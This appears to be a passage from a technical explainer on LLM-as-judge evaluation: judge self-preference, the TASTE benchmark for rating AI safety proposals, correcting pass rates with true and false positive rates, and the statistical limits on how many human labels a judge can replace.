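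*Verification Mirage* and Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour their own answers and those of similar models. In some model families, larger judges show this preference less, but they still show it. The preference matters more for evaluation than for best-of-N. If a judge inflates the scores of all a generator's candidates equally, its choice between them stays the same. But when the judge compares that generator with a competitor, the inflated scores can decide which one ranks first.

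### Judging research without an answer key

Some work has no answer key and may never have one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

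Even the human labels took a lot of work. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, those they held with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels on the final 92 pairs 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. No other model was clearly different from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that Fable 5 beats chance is also weak. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to reach about 60%. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

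Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and had no web search, so both might do better with more effort.

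A poor result on this benchmark means that a model's scores differ from these researchers' scores, not necessarily that the model's scores are wrong. Without a better standard, nobody can tell whether they are wrong or show that they are good enough to replace the researchers' scores.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

When reliable labels exist for some of the answers, they can be used to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. Let $P$ be the pass rate, the share of a system's answers that the judge accepts, and let $\theta$ be the system's true accuracy. With $t$ and $f$ again the judge's true and false positive rates,

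$$P=t\theta+f(1-\theta)=f+(t-f)\theta, \qquad \theta=\frac{P-f}{t-f}$$

In this invented example, the correction reverses the ranking of two models:

| | Pass rate | t | f | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 53.3% |
| Model B | 66% | 0.9 | 0.4 | (0.66 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 52.0% |

Model B passes more often only because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. This could happen because B comes from the judge's own family, or because B is a strong generator whose errors are harder to notice. If the judge had the same $t$ and $f$ for both models, with $t$ above $f$, the pass rates would rank the models correctly even though they misstated each model's accuracy. Ranking models therefore requires less of a judge than measuring their accuracy, but it still requires equal error rates, which a developer can check only with labelled answers from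 both models.

The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If $f$ for model B were 0.38 instead of 0.40, B's true accuracy would be 53.8% and B would be ahead again. If people labelled 1,250 of B's answers and found 600 wrong, the standard error of the measured $f$ would be 0.02, as large as the difference that changes the ranking.

Those labels would also measure B's accuracy directly, without a judge, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Using them only to estimate $t$ and $f$ for the formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points, even if the judge has marked enough other answers to make $P$ exact. For a judge this weak, the correction formula is worse than ignoring the judge. The best combination of the labels and the verdicts lowers the standard error to 1.2 points, only a small improvement on the labels alone.

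### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

One way to combine them is prediction-powered inference. People label $n$ answers, and the judge marks these and a much larger set of $N$. If $\bar{s}_n$ is the accuracy according to people, and $\bar{v}_n$ and $\bar{v}_N$ are the judge's pass rates on the small and large sets, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}=\bar{s}_n+\lambda\,(\bar{v}_N-\bar{v}_n)$$

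If the judge accepts a larger share of the small set than of the large one, the small set was probably easier than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The judge's overall leniency cancels out because it affects both pass rates equally. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the ground truth.

With the best weight and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

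$$\rho^2=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(t-f)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

A short argument shows why, for a judge that says only yes or no and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Its verdict is right with probability $t\theta+(1-f)(1-\theta)$. If this is no higher than the model's accuracy $\theta$, then

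$$(1-f)(1-\theta)\le(1-t)\theta$$

The left side is the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, and the right side is the share that are correct and rejected. At least half of the judge's rejections are therefore mistakes. The most informative judge that meets this condition never accepts a wrong answer, and exactly half of its rejections are mistakes. Its acceptances are certain, but a rejected answer is as uncertain as a coin toss. The judge rejects a share $2(1-\theta)$ of the answers, and each rejected answer has variance ¼, so the uncertainty that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

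$$\frac{2(1-\theta)\times\frac14}{\theta(1-\theta)}=\frac{1}{2\theta}$$

Since $\theta$ can't exceed 1, this fraction is always at least one half. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the fraction is 62.5%, so the reduction is at most 37.5%.

The next table follows one fairly good judge, with $t=0.95$ and $f=0.10$, as the model it evaluates improves. The rates are invented.

| Model's accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | Human labels still needed |
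|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 94.75% | 59% |
| 99% | 94.95% | 87% |

The judge replaces almost three quarters of the labels for the weakest model but only an eighth for the strongest. Its error rates are the same throughout, but the strongest model gives so few wrong answers that most of the judge's rejections are mistakes. A larger and more accurate judge would postpone this drop in savings, but the developer of the strongest model may have no stronger judge to use. When Dorner, Nastl and Hardt tested the methods on real data, the savings were even smaller than the theorem's maximum.

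The result assumes that people label a random sample of the answers the judge marks, and that the method removes the judge's bias using only those labels. Someone who already knew $t$ and $f$ for this model could use the correction formula without any new labels. The short argument also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the judge gives only a verdict. A judge that also gave a well-calibrated probability could provide more information.

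The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate than the model. On a question with two options, a judge that compares the model's answer with its own is right exactly when its own answer is right, so judging is no easier than solving. On other tasks, such as finding a contradiction in a long solution, a judge can be much better at checking than either it or the model is at solving, so the limit doesn't apply. A code interpreter or access to the source text can also give a judge this advantage.

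### Methods for uncertain error rates

With only a few dozen human labels, $t$ and $f$ are too uncertain for the correction formula to be of much use. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate $\theta$, $t$ and $f$ together instead. They look for the three values that make all the observed data most probable. An answer labelled by people falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

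| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $\theta t$ | $\theta(1-t)$ |
| Wrong answer | $(1-\theta)f$ | $(1-\theta)(1-f)$ |

An answer that only the judge has marked contributes the probability $P$ if the judge accepted it and $1-P$ if not. The paper estimates the failure rate rather than the accuracy, but the calculation is the same.

Shen and colleagues introduce a limit on how far $t$ and $f$ can move. They calculate a range for each rate from the human labels and allow only values inside it. If the judge accepted 18 of 20 correct answers, for example, $t$ must lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. The range narrows as people label more answers. This limit prevents the calculation from producing implausible rates just because they fit a small sample slightly better.

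The method is somewhat biased because it uses 75% ranges. The true value of each rate falls outside its range about a quarter of the time, which pulls the estimate of accuracy in the wrong direction. The reason for accepting this bias is that the estimate varies less from sample to sample. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all answers alike, including prediction-powered inference. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

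A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates separately for each group, because these rates usually vary with difficulty. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's, equivalent to a typical error about 16% smaller. Both versions need human labels and judge verdicts for answers by the same model, so comparing two models requires a labelled sample from each.
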